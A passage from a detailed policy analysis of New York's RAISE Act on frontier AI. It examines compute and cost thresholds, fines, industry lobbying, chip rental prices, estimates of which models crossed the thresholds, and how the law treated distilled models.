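The B print also removed a duty on newcomers. Under the original print, a company had to write and publish a safety protocol before training its first qualifying model. The protocol could leave out the detailed testing procedure, but it had to describe how the company would protect the model against theft. The A print still required the protocol but allowed the company to send a redacted copy to the state Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services instead of publishing it. Under the B print, a company became a large developer only once it "has trained" a frontier model, so a newcomer had no duties while training its first one. An established developer already had a protocol for its earlier models.

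### Penalties based on compute cost

In the original print, compute cost determined the maximum fines as well as the act's coverage. The maximum was 5 percent of the total compute cost of all the developer's frontier models for a first violation, and 15 percent for a later one. Each new frontier model therefore raised the maximum fine. SB 1047's percentages were twice as high but applied to the cost of a single model.

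This system needed a figure from the company, so the original print required every large developer to send the attorney general its updated total each year with its audit report. It then defined the maximum penalty by the total "as reported by the large developer". If a company broke the law by failing to file its report, there would have been no reported total from which to calculate its maximum fine. A company could also have lowered its maximum by understating its costs, though the bill separately prohibited false statements.

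The A print solved the problem by fixing the maximum penalties at $10 million and $30 million, and it dropped the yearly reports. The fixed amounts match the old percentages at a total compute cost, C, of $200 million:

0.05 × C = $10 million, so C = $200 million

0.15 × C = $30 million, so C = $200 million

Below that total, the fixed maximum is higher than the percentage. Above it, the fixed maximum is lower.

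| Total compute cost of frontier models | Original maximum, first violation | Original maximum, later violation | Fixed maximums |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 million | $5.5 million | $16.5 million | $10 million and $30 million |
| $200 million | $10 million | $30 million | $10 million and $30 million |
| $1 billion | $50 million | $150 million | $10 million and $30 million |
| $3 billion | $150 million | $450 million | $10 million and $30 million |

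The amendment nearly doubled the maximum penalty for a company that had only just crossed the threshold, and cut it by more than 90% for one that had spent $3 billion. This fits poorly with the sponsors' aim of placing the burden on the largest companies. The B print softened the effect slightly by requiring courts to base penalties on the severity of the violation, so a smaller developer could have been fined less than $10 million for a minor failure.

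Dropping the reports also meant that the attorney general would not receive yearly totals showing how much each large developer was spending on frontier models and how it had applied the cost test. Under the B print, a company made its own calculation and did not have to show it to anyone unless the state began an investigation.

### The lobbying over the thresholds

Most of the bill's opponents focused on the audits, responsibility for what other people did with a model, and the burden on start-ups. They did not ask for different compute or dollar thresholds.

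Nine signatories, including the trade groups Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, wrote to legislative leaders on 12 May. Their letter, the R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), objected to the annual audits and to "tying fines to a company's total compute spend and personnel headcount". The letter was nearly right about compute spend, although the original bill tied fines only to the computing used to train frontier models. It was wrong about headcount, because the bill set a penalty of up to $10,000 for each employee whom a company silenced or punished for raising concerns, regardless of how many people it employed.

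The signatories also claimed that the bill exempted Empire AI, a state-backed computing project for New York's universities, and asked why any model should be exempt if such models were dangerous. The exemption in all three prints covers only colleges and universities and does not name Empire AI. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the 2026 amendment added the explicit exemption. The signatories' question was still fair, since a university's $150 million model could be as dangerous as a company's.

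Several requests match later amendments. About thirty investors, including partners at Union Square Ventures, argued against the audits in a letter of 29 May, reproduced in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). They said that there were too few qualified auditors and that audits would delay new models. The Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) made a similar argument on 9 June, the day the B print removed the audits. Bores later said the audits were removed because industry refused to accept them, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*.

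The CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology and communications companies, complained on 3 June about a clause that barred developers from shifting liability to users by contract. That clause was also gone six days later. The timing suggests that these letters had some influence, but a sponsor has given a reason only for the change to the audits.

Only the claim about start-ups can be checked directly against the thresholds. The investors wrote that the bill would burden "individual developers and smaller teams". Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, warned of heavy compliance costs for "startups and smaller companies", though it was discussing several bills. Neither mentioned the thresholds. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups and venture firms that includes Andreessen Horowitz, circulated a memo against the RAISE Act and two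 other AI bills. According to City & State's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025), the memo suggested that even students could face rules meant for companies like OpenAI.

The RAISE Act's text does not support these warnings. A student, or a start-up with a $20 million computing budget, could not train a paragraph (a) model. During the Assembly debate, one member asked whether a company could face penalties for sorting names in an Excel spreadsheet. Bores answered that Excel would not count as artificial intelligence under the bill and would not meet either threshold.

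Estimates of how many companies the act would cover were small. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, estimated a number in the high single digits or perhaps the low double digits. Mowshowitz quoted a forecast by o3-pro, an OpenAI model, that about six American companies would be training frontier models by 2029 and about six more would be making distilled ones. TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* went further and suggested that no model then available had cost $100 million to train. These are rough guesses, but all are far below the 9,000 start-ups that the Chamber of Progress said would receive an "eviction notice".

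*Protect New York's Tech Economy*, part of the American Innovators Network's campaign for a veto, claims that the $100 million cost test covered a company's entire life and all its research, so that "every startup will eventually be covered". It is right that the total had no time limit, but wrong about research and start-ups. Only the final training runs of frontier models counted, so a start-up could spend $30 million a year on research for ten years without adding to its total. The group also argued that more organisations would reach the threshold as training became more efficient, but greater efficiency would have the opposite effect because it lowers the cost of training a given model.

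The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open-source AI, made a similar error. Its campaign page stated that developers who spent more than $5 million on a frontier model had duties under the act. A footnote on the page gave the correct definition, with $100 million for an ordinary frontier model and $5 million for a distilled one. The page also wrongly described foreign developers as outside the act's scope. A foreign company would have been covered if its model met both thresholds and was in use in New York.

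The AI Alliance (2025) made a more serious criticism in its earlier letter to legislators, on 10 June. It called the number of training operations an "arbitrary figure" and a bad proxy for risk, because efficient smaller models already competed with the largest ones. It did not mention the $100 million test. If the AI Alliance was right about smaller models, the bill left out some that mattered. That is a reason to replace or widen the compute test, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's main complaint that the bill would burden too many developers.

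The AI Alliance had a better argument about indirect effects. Many start-ups build their products on open models released by large companies. If those companies stopped releasing them because they could not control how others used them, the start-ups would suffer even if they fell below the $100 million threshold and had no duties of their own. The argument depends on how the large companies would have reacted, and Bores thought they were unlikely to withdraw their models from New York, according to AINews. The AI Alliance was also speaking for some of these companies. Its members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, according to the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists.

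Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, raised a narrower concern. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that he called some of the key definitions too broad or unclear and saw "a real risk to smaller companies". Dazed linked this risk to possible steep fines for minor or accidental violations. Gounardes replied that the thresholds were meant to exempt small companies. He was right about companies below them, but Clark's concern has some merit for the smallest companies above them. A $10 million fine is about 9 percent of a total compute cost of $110 million, but 1 percent of $1 billion. The percentage-based fines in the original print would have avoided that difference.

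Supporters of the bill also said little in public about the thresholds. Encode AI, an advocacy group, welcomed the act as a way to avoid repeating the failure to regulate social media. Mowshowitz thought the bill was too weak on its own but accepted the $100 million test, which he expected to limit the act to a handful of major companies. One reader of his article regretted that the B print dropped the A print's whistleblower protections.

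## What do 10^26 operations cost, and which test decides?

Under the RAISE Act as passed, the cost test could exempt a model above the compute line only when 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million at market prices. That cost depends on the speed of the chips, how busy the developer keeps them and the hourly price of renting them:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

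The peak rate is the manufacturer's maximum. Utilisation is the share of that rate that training achieves. It is below 100% because chips sometimes wait for data from memory or from other chips. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Denain and Wu (2026) used the same formula to estimate training costs in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which they wrote for Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects data on AI models.

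### From operations to chip-hours

The H100 is a data-centre chip that many developers have used for training. Its maker, NVIDIA, lists a peak of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes a pattern of zeros in the numbers that lets the chip skip half the work. Ordinary training lacks this pattern, so the usable "dense" rate is about 989 trillion. At 40 percent utilisation:

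989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour

10^26 ÷ (1.42 × 10^18) ≈ 70.2 million chip-hours

$100 million ÷ 70.2 million chip-hours ≈ $1.42 per chip-hour

At $1.42 an hour, the two tests coincide. Above that price the compute line decides, and below it the cost test does.

The 40 percent utilisation figure is a fairly generous assumption. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for most kinds of training on the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections. They assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating text. At 25 percent utilisation, 10^26 operations take 112 million H100-hours, and the break-even price falls to 89 cents per H100-hour. Lower utilisation raises the cost per operation, so the cost test is less likely to exempt anyone.

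The H100's successor, the B200, performs 2,250 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, according to Lockwood. The same calculation for the B200 gives 30.9 million chip-hours and a break-even price of $3.24 per chip-hour.

Both chips work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. An NVIDIA datasheet (2026) lists 36,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second for a machine with eight B200s, or 4,500 trillion per chip. The act counted operations regardless of precision, so training in 8-bit could halve the cost of reaching the compute threshold.

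| Chip and precision | Dense peak, trillion operations per second | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Break-even price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 70 million | $1.42 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 35 million | $2.85 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2,250 | 31 million | $3.24 |
| B200, 8-bit | 4,500 | 15 million | $6.48 |

The 8-bit rows are upper limits, because developers usually keep some sensitive steps in 16-bit and a chip that calculates faster can spend more of its time waiting for data. At 30 percent utilisation, the 8-bit break-even prices fall to $2.14 for the H100 and $4.86 for the B200. MiniMax-M2 was the only model in Denain and Wu's sample that used 8-bit training.

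Newer chips raise the break-even price further. NVIDIA gives preliminary dense rates for its next generation, Rubin, of 4,000 trillion operations a second in 16-bit training and 17,500 trillion in 8-bit. At 40 percent utilisation, the break-even prices are $5.76 and $25.20 per chip-hour. For a developer training on Rubin chips in 8-bit, the cost test would therefore be the stricter one unless each chip rented for more than $25.20 an hour.

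### Cloud prices in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI assumed that training in 2024 cost $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, a range around the general industry rate of about $2. At those prices, 10^26 operations in 16-bit cost between $105 million and $211 million. Wiener's claim in May 2024 that training at the compute threshold cost over $100 million was therefore about right, and the cost test would have exempted nobody who trained in 16-bit at those prices.

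Prices since then have varied widely between sellers. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), a compilation from July, lists the H100 at $1.38 to $1.49 an hour on marketplaces and small clouds, and at up to $12.29 from the largest cloud companies. Google charged about $11.06. A 16-bit run of 10^26 operations would cost $97 million at the lowest of these prices and $863 million at the highest.

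Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also sells reservations for blocks of chips. *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* includes an example from March 2025 that works out at $3.93 per H100-hour. By the summer of 2026, an H100-hour cost $5.19 in AWS's main US regions, and a B200-hour cost $12.36.

Most large customers negotiate longer contracts. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Even $1.70 is above the 16-bit break-even price.

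The B200's price is harder to establish. Tunguz, a venture investor, reported that the data firm Ornn's index of short-term rentals rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that another firm, Silicon Data, put the price at just under $5 in January and at $5.50 to $5.80 by August. The break-even price of $3.24 lies between the two firms' figures for early 2026, so the choice of index would have determined which test decided. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that Nebius, a specialist cloud company, raised its B200 price to $8.50 from 1 October.

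The table shows the cost of 10^26 operations at these prices and 40 percent utilisation. If that cost is below $100 million, the cost test determines whether a model is covered; otherwise, the compute threshold does.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost in 16-bit | Cost in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| H100, $1.38 (cheapest marketplace, July 2026) | $97 million | $48 million |
| H100, $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | $119 million | $60 million |
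| H100, $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | $165 million | $82 million |
| H100, $3.93 (AWS reservation, March 2025) | $276 million | $138 million |
| H100, $5.19 (AWS reservation, summer 2026) | $364 million | $182 million |
| H100, $11.06 (Google, July 2026) | $777 million | $388 million |
| B200, $2.31 (Ornn index, early March 2026) | $71 million | $36 million |
| B200, $5.50 (Silicon Data, August 2026) | $170 million | $85 million |
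| B200, $8.50 (Nebius, October 2026) | $262 million | $131 million |
| B200, $12.36 (AWS reservation, summer 2026) | $381 million | $191 million |

For models trained in 16-bit, the cost test decides only at the cheapest marketplace price for an H100 and at the B200's March low, and an average of published prices would rarely have been that low. For models trained in 8-bit, it decides at half the prices in the table. At $2.35 per H100-hour, for example, such a model would have needed more than 1.21 × 10^26 operations to cost over $100 million.

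Rental prices for computing rose in 2026, contrary to the assumption in the debate over SB 1047 that computing would keep getting cheaper and the cost test would exempt more models each year. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites Ornn data showing that the H100's rental price had risen 35 percent since January and the B200's 120 percent. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand for AI services, especially coding tools, and to a memory shortage that made new servers expensive. At AWS's reservation prices, moving from the H100 to the B200 would not have made 16-bit training any cheaper. Had New York kept its cost test, the savings relevant to it in 2026 would have come mainly from 8-bit training.

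### Choosing an average price

The B print required "average published market prices", and the word "published" suggests list prices. But a chip can have several list prices. AWS's *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025) gives separate rates for on-demand rental and for one-year and three-year commitments, with lower rates for longer commitments.

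A developer training a frontier model would probably not pay any of these prices. SemiAnalysis reports that AI labs dominate four- to five-year contracts, which they negotiate privately for tens of thousands of chips. A large training run can last months, but AWS's reservations run from one day to several weeks, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. Large customers also get discounts, usually a percentage off the public price, so AWS's 15 percent increase in January 2026 raised their bills by 15 percent too, according to InfoQ (2026).

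The act did not make clear whether a published survey of private contracts would count. SemiAnalysis publishes its one-year H100 price for free, so a developer could argue that it is a published market price. The attorney general could reply that the underlying contracts are private and that the legislature added "published" for a reason. If such a survey had counted, the cost test would have exempted more models, because contract prices are generally lower.

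Which sellers the average includes could also change the result. *AquiLLM* (2026), an evaluation of a tool for searching scientific papers, found H100 prices that September of about $2 to $3.50 an hour at specialist clouds and $7 to $11 at the largest providers. At $2.75, the middle of the specialist range, an 8-bit run of 10^26 operations on H100s costs $96 million and falls below the threshold. If the developer gives equal weight to the middle of both ranges, the average is about $5.88 and the run costs $206 million, which is above the threshold.

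Averaging prices across different chips also causes problems, because a B200 performs more than twice as many operations per hour as an H100. Until October 2026, Nebius charged $3.85 an hour for an H100 and $7.15 for a B200. Performing 10^26 operations in 8-bit on B200s would cost $110 million at the B200 price, but $85 million at the average of the two prices, $5.50. Pricing each chip separately would make more sense, but the act referred only to "cloud compute". A company that designed its own chips and didn't rent them out would have no published price and would have to choose a substitute.

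SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* suggests what a workable definition needs. It calculates a separate hourly index for each chip, using a weighted average of prices from large clouds, specialist clouds and marketplaces, together with contract surveys. New York could have removed most of the uncertainty, at little cost to developers, by naming an index or having an agency publish one each quarter.

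The pricing date could matter as much as the method. AWS cut its on-demand H100 price by 44 percent from 1 June 2025. If the whole market had done the same, a run that cost $150 million at 31 May prices would have cost $84 million a day later. In 2026, rising prices favored companies that started early. At the Ornn index's prices, a 16-bit run of 10^26 operations on B200s would have cost $71 million in early March and $153 million six weeks later. A developer that started in early March would have stayed exempt even if most of its training took place after the increase.

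Using rental prices made it possible to compare companies that rent chips with companies that own them. An owner's accounts depend on when it bought the chips and how many years it expects to use them, so two owners could report different costs for the same training. The act required only the number of chip-hours and a market price. But its wording, which began with "the cost incurred to pay for compute", was an awkward fit for owners, and it did not mention hours when chips stood idle after a failure.

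A developer's assessment had to be reasonable, which left the developer little freedom for a 16-bit run on H100s, because reaching an average price below $1.42 would have meant ignoring almost every seller. The developer had much more freedom for 8-bit runs, where some plausible averages fell above the threshold and others below it.

### Spending outside the final training run

A model's final training run accounts for a small part of its development cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. The final training runs of the models it released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025 cost about $500 million, or 9.6 percent of the total. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models.

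These numbers are uncertain. They come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included forecasts for the end of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the period was two years, so it doubled that figure to $2 billion.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern in the stock market listing documents of two smaller Chinese companies. Over about a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development, of which 22.6 percent, or roughly $32 million, went to final training runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, also over about a year, of which 12.3 percent, or roughly $27 million, went to final runs. Both totals exceed $100 million, but neither company came close to that on final runs alone, so changing what the test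 counted would have affected them far more than any dispute about average prices.

Those percentages are shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs and waiting time, so final runs account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

Epoch AI's figures also include the later stages of training in the final run, but the act left it unclear whether those stages counted. For OpenAI's reasoning models of 2024, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1 and 30 percent as many operations as the original model. Its share of the cost can be much higher, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. If a main run costs $80 million and reinforcement learning adds a fifth as many operations at a quarter of the utilisation, the second stage costs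 $64 million. The total is then $144 million, and the model passes the cost test only if the second stage counts.

### Rules for counting

Pistillo and colleagues note that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final run on the main body of text, while the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven rules for such counts, intended to make the results hard to manipulate without discouraging safety work. The B print followed few of these rules, which were not written for any particular law.

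| Principle of Casper and colleagues | RAISE Act, B print |
|---|---|
| Count all the cost and compute that went into the finished system | Counted only the final training run towards cost |
| Exclude resources that others had made freely available | No specific rule |
| Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society | No exclusion |
| Allow reasonable estimates | Allowed for cost |
| Require itemised reports that regulators can audit | No report of costs |
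| Use independent thresholds for cost and compute | Required a model to exceed both |
| Update thresholds and counting rules regularly | No mechanism |

They recommend that either the cost threshold or the compute threshold trigger duties by itself, because a developer can shift work between things that cost money and things that use computing. For example, a developer can replace data written by people, which is expensive but needs almost no computing, with data generated by a model, which is cheap but needs a lot. When a law requires both conditions, as New York's did, a developer can avoid the duties by staying below only one threshold.

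Their example applies only partly to the RAISE Act, since paying people to write data would not have counted towards its compute cost. Both of the Act's tests measured computing, so they could give different results only because of the price per operation or because some work counted towards one test and not the other. An independent cost threshold would still have covered a company that used its chips very inefficiently, such as one that spent $130 million on 8 × 10^25 operations. It would also have been a check when the number of operations was uncertain. Casper and colleagues give the example of a developer that buys answers from another company's model and can tell from its invoices what they cost, even though it may not know how much computing they took.

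Casper and colleagues contrast their rules with earlier guidance from the European Commission and from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. They object to practices in that guidance such as counting only the training that leads directly to the finished model, and leaving out repeated calculations and abandoned branches, which are stretches of training that the developer discards before returning to an earlier saved copy. The Commission's draft does count data preparation and the training of a teacher model used for distillation. The Forum's method leaves out the teacher, which Casper and colleagues consider the most serious loophole.

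Counting repeated calculations can put a model over the compute threshold. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when working out how to adjust the model's weights. If they repeat the whole prediction step, training takes about eight operations per weight per token instead of six. A model with 8 × 10^25 operations excluding repeats would then have about 1.07 × 10^26 in total. The RAISE Act covered models "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, which most naturally means every operation the chips performed, but it did not specify whether repeated calculations count.

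New York's cost test was closer to the Forum's approach because it excluded experiments and data preparation. One practical argument for excluding them is that a final run has a clear beginning and end, whereas one experiment may contribute to several models. Casper and colleagues accept that basic research creates grey areas, and would have companies explain their choices in an itemised report. New York's original print required a yearly total but no breakdown, and the A print removed the requirement for a total. The two sides also have different interests. The Forum represents companies that such laws would regulate, while Schreier works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI and funds his two co-authors.

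### Which models were above the lines

Most developers do not publish how many operations they used to train a model, so outsiders estimate it from the model's size and data, from the chips and duration of the run, or from test scores. As of about mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, but gave only two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a figure above 10^26. A more recent Epoch AI summary adds xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26.

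The costs below are calculated for H100s running at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilisation, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, except for GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI estimated the chips and duration directly.

| Model | Developer and release | Estimated operations | Estimated compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | $530 million to $1.05 billion |
| Grok-3 | xAI, February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | $480 million to $970 million |
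| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | $160 million to $320 million |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25, low precision | $130 million to $1.2 billion |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta, still in training when listed | 5.2 × 10^25, preliminary | $55 million to $110 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google, 2025 | Probably above 10^25, no figure | No estimate |

Only xAI was clearly above both thresholds. Epoch AI rates its estimate for Grok-3 as high-precision, and even if the true figure were a third as large, the model would have used about 1.5 × 10^26 operations. At $1.50 an hour, training would still have cost about $160 million. This casts doubt on TechCrunch's suggestion in June 2025 that no model then available had cost $100 million to train.

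Claude Opus 4 probably exceeded both thresholds, but the evidence is thin. Epoch AI inferred its size from earlier Anthropic models and estimated that it probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, a range that extends well below the compute threshold. In Epoch AI's wider database, figures labeled "speculative" may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction, according to its documentation. Anthropic's cheaper models were below both thresholds. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

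GPT-4.5 is the most difficult case. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the low ends gives 86 million chip-hours, or $130 million at $1.50 an hour, so the model very likely passed the cost test. At 40 percent utilisation, those chip-hours would produce at least 1.2 × 10^26 operations. But Epoch AI's list gives GPT-4.5 only 6.4 × 10^25, which implies utilisation of about 21 percent at most. Either OpenAI used its chips unusually inefficiently, or one of the estimates is wrong. Epoch AI has said that it has better evidence for the chips and duration than for the operations, which makes the higher count more plausible. But it remains unclear whether GPT-4.5 crossed the compute line and would have been a frontier model.

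A newer model doesn't necessarily use more training compute. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less than GPT-4.5 did. If GPT-4.5 was below the compute threshold, GPT-5 was too.

There appear to be no public estimates of training compute for the leading models of 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's summary still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September 2026, but this reflects what companies disclose and is weak evidence of how large the newest models are. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI, so it would be surprising if none of its final training runs cost $100 million, one five-hundredth of that amount. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* forecast about ten notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026, but developers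 have published too little to check the forecast.

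## How did the act treat models distilled from larger ones?

A compute line counts only the arithmetic of a model's own training, and a student can leave most of the expensive arithmetic to its teacher. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with one trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens. It then trains a student with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, including 100 billion that the teacher has written:

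teacher's training: 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

teacher's writing: 2 × 10^12 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^23 operations

student's training: 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations

At one dollar per 10^18 operations, training the teacher costs $120 million, generating its text for the student costs $200,000, and training the student costs $6 million. Training the student uses about a seventeenth of the operations set as the compute threshold. The student benefits from the $120 million spent on the teacher, but that money had already been spent, possibly by another company.

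The 2025 text of the RAISE Act dealt with such students in paragraph (b) of its definition of a frontier model, the distillation clause.

### How much computing distillation saves

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, list distillation among several techniques that let a developer stay under a compute threshold without losing capability. In one set of earlier experiments they cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary models with 60 percent less training compute. Another team distilled a small model, MiniMA, from Meta's LLaMA2-7B with a fiftieth of the compute. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model distilled from ChatGPT and GPT-4, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. From these results and some related techniques, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate a saving of up to about tenfold.

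The results range from 2.5-fold to fiftyfold partly because they measure different things. The 60 percent figure compares models of equal performance, which is the comparison a legislator needs. The figures for MiniMA and Orca compare a student with a larger model, and if the student is also less able, some of the apparent saving is lower quality. Other examples in the paper concern only size. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that these experiments were not designed to measure savings in compute. They also knew of no model above 10^26 operations at the end of 2024, so none of the teachers was known to exceed that level.

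More recent work is consistent with this. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that models distilled from leading reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can do well on mathematics and coding tests at a fraction of the training cost. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also lists distillation as a threat to compute thresholds, but it cites Pistillo and Villalobos for this, so it adds no separate evidence.

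### The words of the clause

The distillation clause applied to models distilled from a paragraph (a) model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations and at a cost of more than $100 million. All three prints published by the New York State Senate define knowledge distillation identically, as any "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

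In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that come with the right answer. The usual way of distilling a language model is to train the student on the teacher's written answers, which fits this definition well. "Supervised learning" less clearly covers mixing the teacher's writing into the main training run, because engineers often call next-word prediction on ordinary text "self-supervised".

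The clause would probably not have applied to distillation by reinforcement learning alone, because a student whose teacher only scores its attempts never sees a right answer to copy. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a related technique called reincarnation, in which developers use an already trained agent to speed up the reinforcement learning of a new one. A developer that combined supervised and reinforcement methods would have had a weaker argument that the clause didn't apply, because the definition covered "any" supervised technique, even if it was used alongside others. Developers may well combine the two. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a February 2026 letter in which OpenAI described Chinese developers as combining synthetic data with "reinforcement-style preference optimisation".

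The act did not specify how to measure whether a model was "smaller". A student could have fewer total weights than its teacher but use more of them for each token. A student the same size as its teacher would fall outside the clause on any measure. For example, training a second trillion-weight model on 5 trillion tokens, many of them generated by the first, would take 3 × 10^25 operations and cost $30 million. That is too little for paragraph (a), and the model is no smaller than its teacher, as paragraph (b) required it to be, so it would not have been a frontier model, even though the $6 million student would have been.

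The act gave no test for "similar or equivalent capabilities", whereas the performance route that California dropped from SB 1047 referred to common benchmarks. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that students were never meant to reproduce every property of their teachers, and that developers should measure what is lost against the intended use instead of a universal threshold. For the RAISE Act, the relevant abilities would have been those that could contribute to critical harm. But if a student matched its teacher in weapons chemistry and was poor at everything else, a court might not have considered their capabilities "similar". A student can also outperform its teacher, and a court would presumably treat better capabilities as at least equivalent, though the text left that open.

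The act covered a distilled model only if its teacher was a paragraph (a) model. If a lab distilled an $8 million model from a $150 million one, and then a $6 million model from the $8 million one, the last model was not a frontier model. The attorney general could have argued that the original teacher's abilities reached the last model through the $8 million model, but the clause referred to applying distillation to a paragraph (a) model. A model distilled from a teacher trained with 9 × 10^25 operations was also outside the definition.

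A distilled model could be a frontier model regardless of who owned its teacher. The university exemption applied to universities as developers, not to their models, so a model that a company distilled for $6 million from a university's $150 million research model would still have been a frontier model.

The act set no minimum share of teacher output. Under a literal reading, a model that learned from even one answer by a larger model had used that model's output, and the public internet is full of chatbot text. The word "applying" in "applying knowledge distillation" suggests something more deliberate, but many cases fall in between. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a newspaper's claim that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data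 for its Inkling model. The clause could have applied only if one of those teachers was a paragraph (a) model and larger than Inkling. Even then, the act gave no way to decide whether early training data was enough.

A developer that distilled someone else's model might not have known whether the act covered the smaller model. To find out, it would have needed the larger model's compute cost, its number of weights and the number of operations used to train it, which the companies with the leading models seldom publish. The developer could not have forced them to disclose those figures, though the attorney general could have demanded them in an investigation.

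*New York's RAISE Act* (Eden, 2026), a law firm's critique, describes the cost that had to exceed $5 million as the compute cost of the distillation technique, but the B print referred to the compute cost of the model that distillation produced. Suppose a developer spends $40 million training a model on ordinary text and another $1 million training it on a teacher's answers. The relevant cost is $1 million under Eden's description, which would exempt the model, but at least $40 million under the statute's wording, unless a court read "final training run" to mean only the last stage.

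### The $5 million floor

The New York State Senate's original print and the A print set no minimum training cost for distilled models. Under both, a model that cost $500 to train was a frontier model if it was distilled from a paragraph (a) model. The B print added a minimum, which changed which small models a large developer had to treat as frontier models and which ones counted towards the $100 million total.

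| Case | Original and A prints | B print |
|---|---|---|
| A lab with a $150 million paragraph (a) model makes a $2 million student | The student is a frontier model and the lab has duties for it | The student is not a frontier model |
| An outside firm makes a $6 million student and has no other frontier model | The student is a frontier model, but the firm has no duties | Same |
| An outside firm makes 20 students at just over $5 million each | The firm is a large developer | Same |
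| An outside firm makes one $6 million student and 48 students at $2 million each | The firm's total is $102 million, so it is a large developer | Only $6 million counts, so the firm has no duties |

In the first case, the earlier prints would have required a safety protocol and test records for the $2 million student model. The B print required them only for the lab's larger models. But it also defined critical harm to include harm "materially enabled by" a large developer's use of a frontier model. Training a student is a use of the teacher model, so if criminals built a weapon with the student's help, the attorney general might have argued that the lab's use of the teacher had enabled the harm.

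The clause made the $6 million student a frontier model, apparently because a cheap copy can be as dangerous as an expensive original, but its developer was still $94 million short of the spending that would trigger any duties.

A firm that made only students needed 20 of them at just over $5 million each, 13 at $8 million or four at $30 million to pass $100 million in total. A single student costing more than $100 million would also have been enough, even if it took fewer than 10^26 operations, because the clause set no compute threshold for students. But a firm with $100 million to spend would seldom want to distill 20 small models from other companies' models. In practice, the clause mainly affected labs that already had a paragraph (a) model, by extending their duties to their own students costing more than $5 million.

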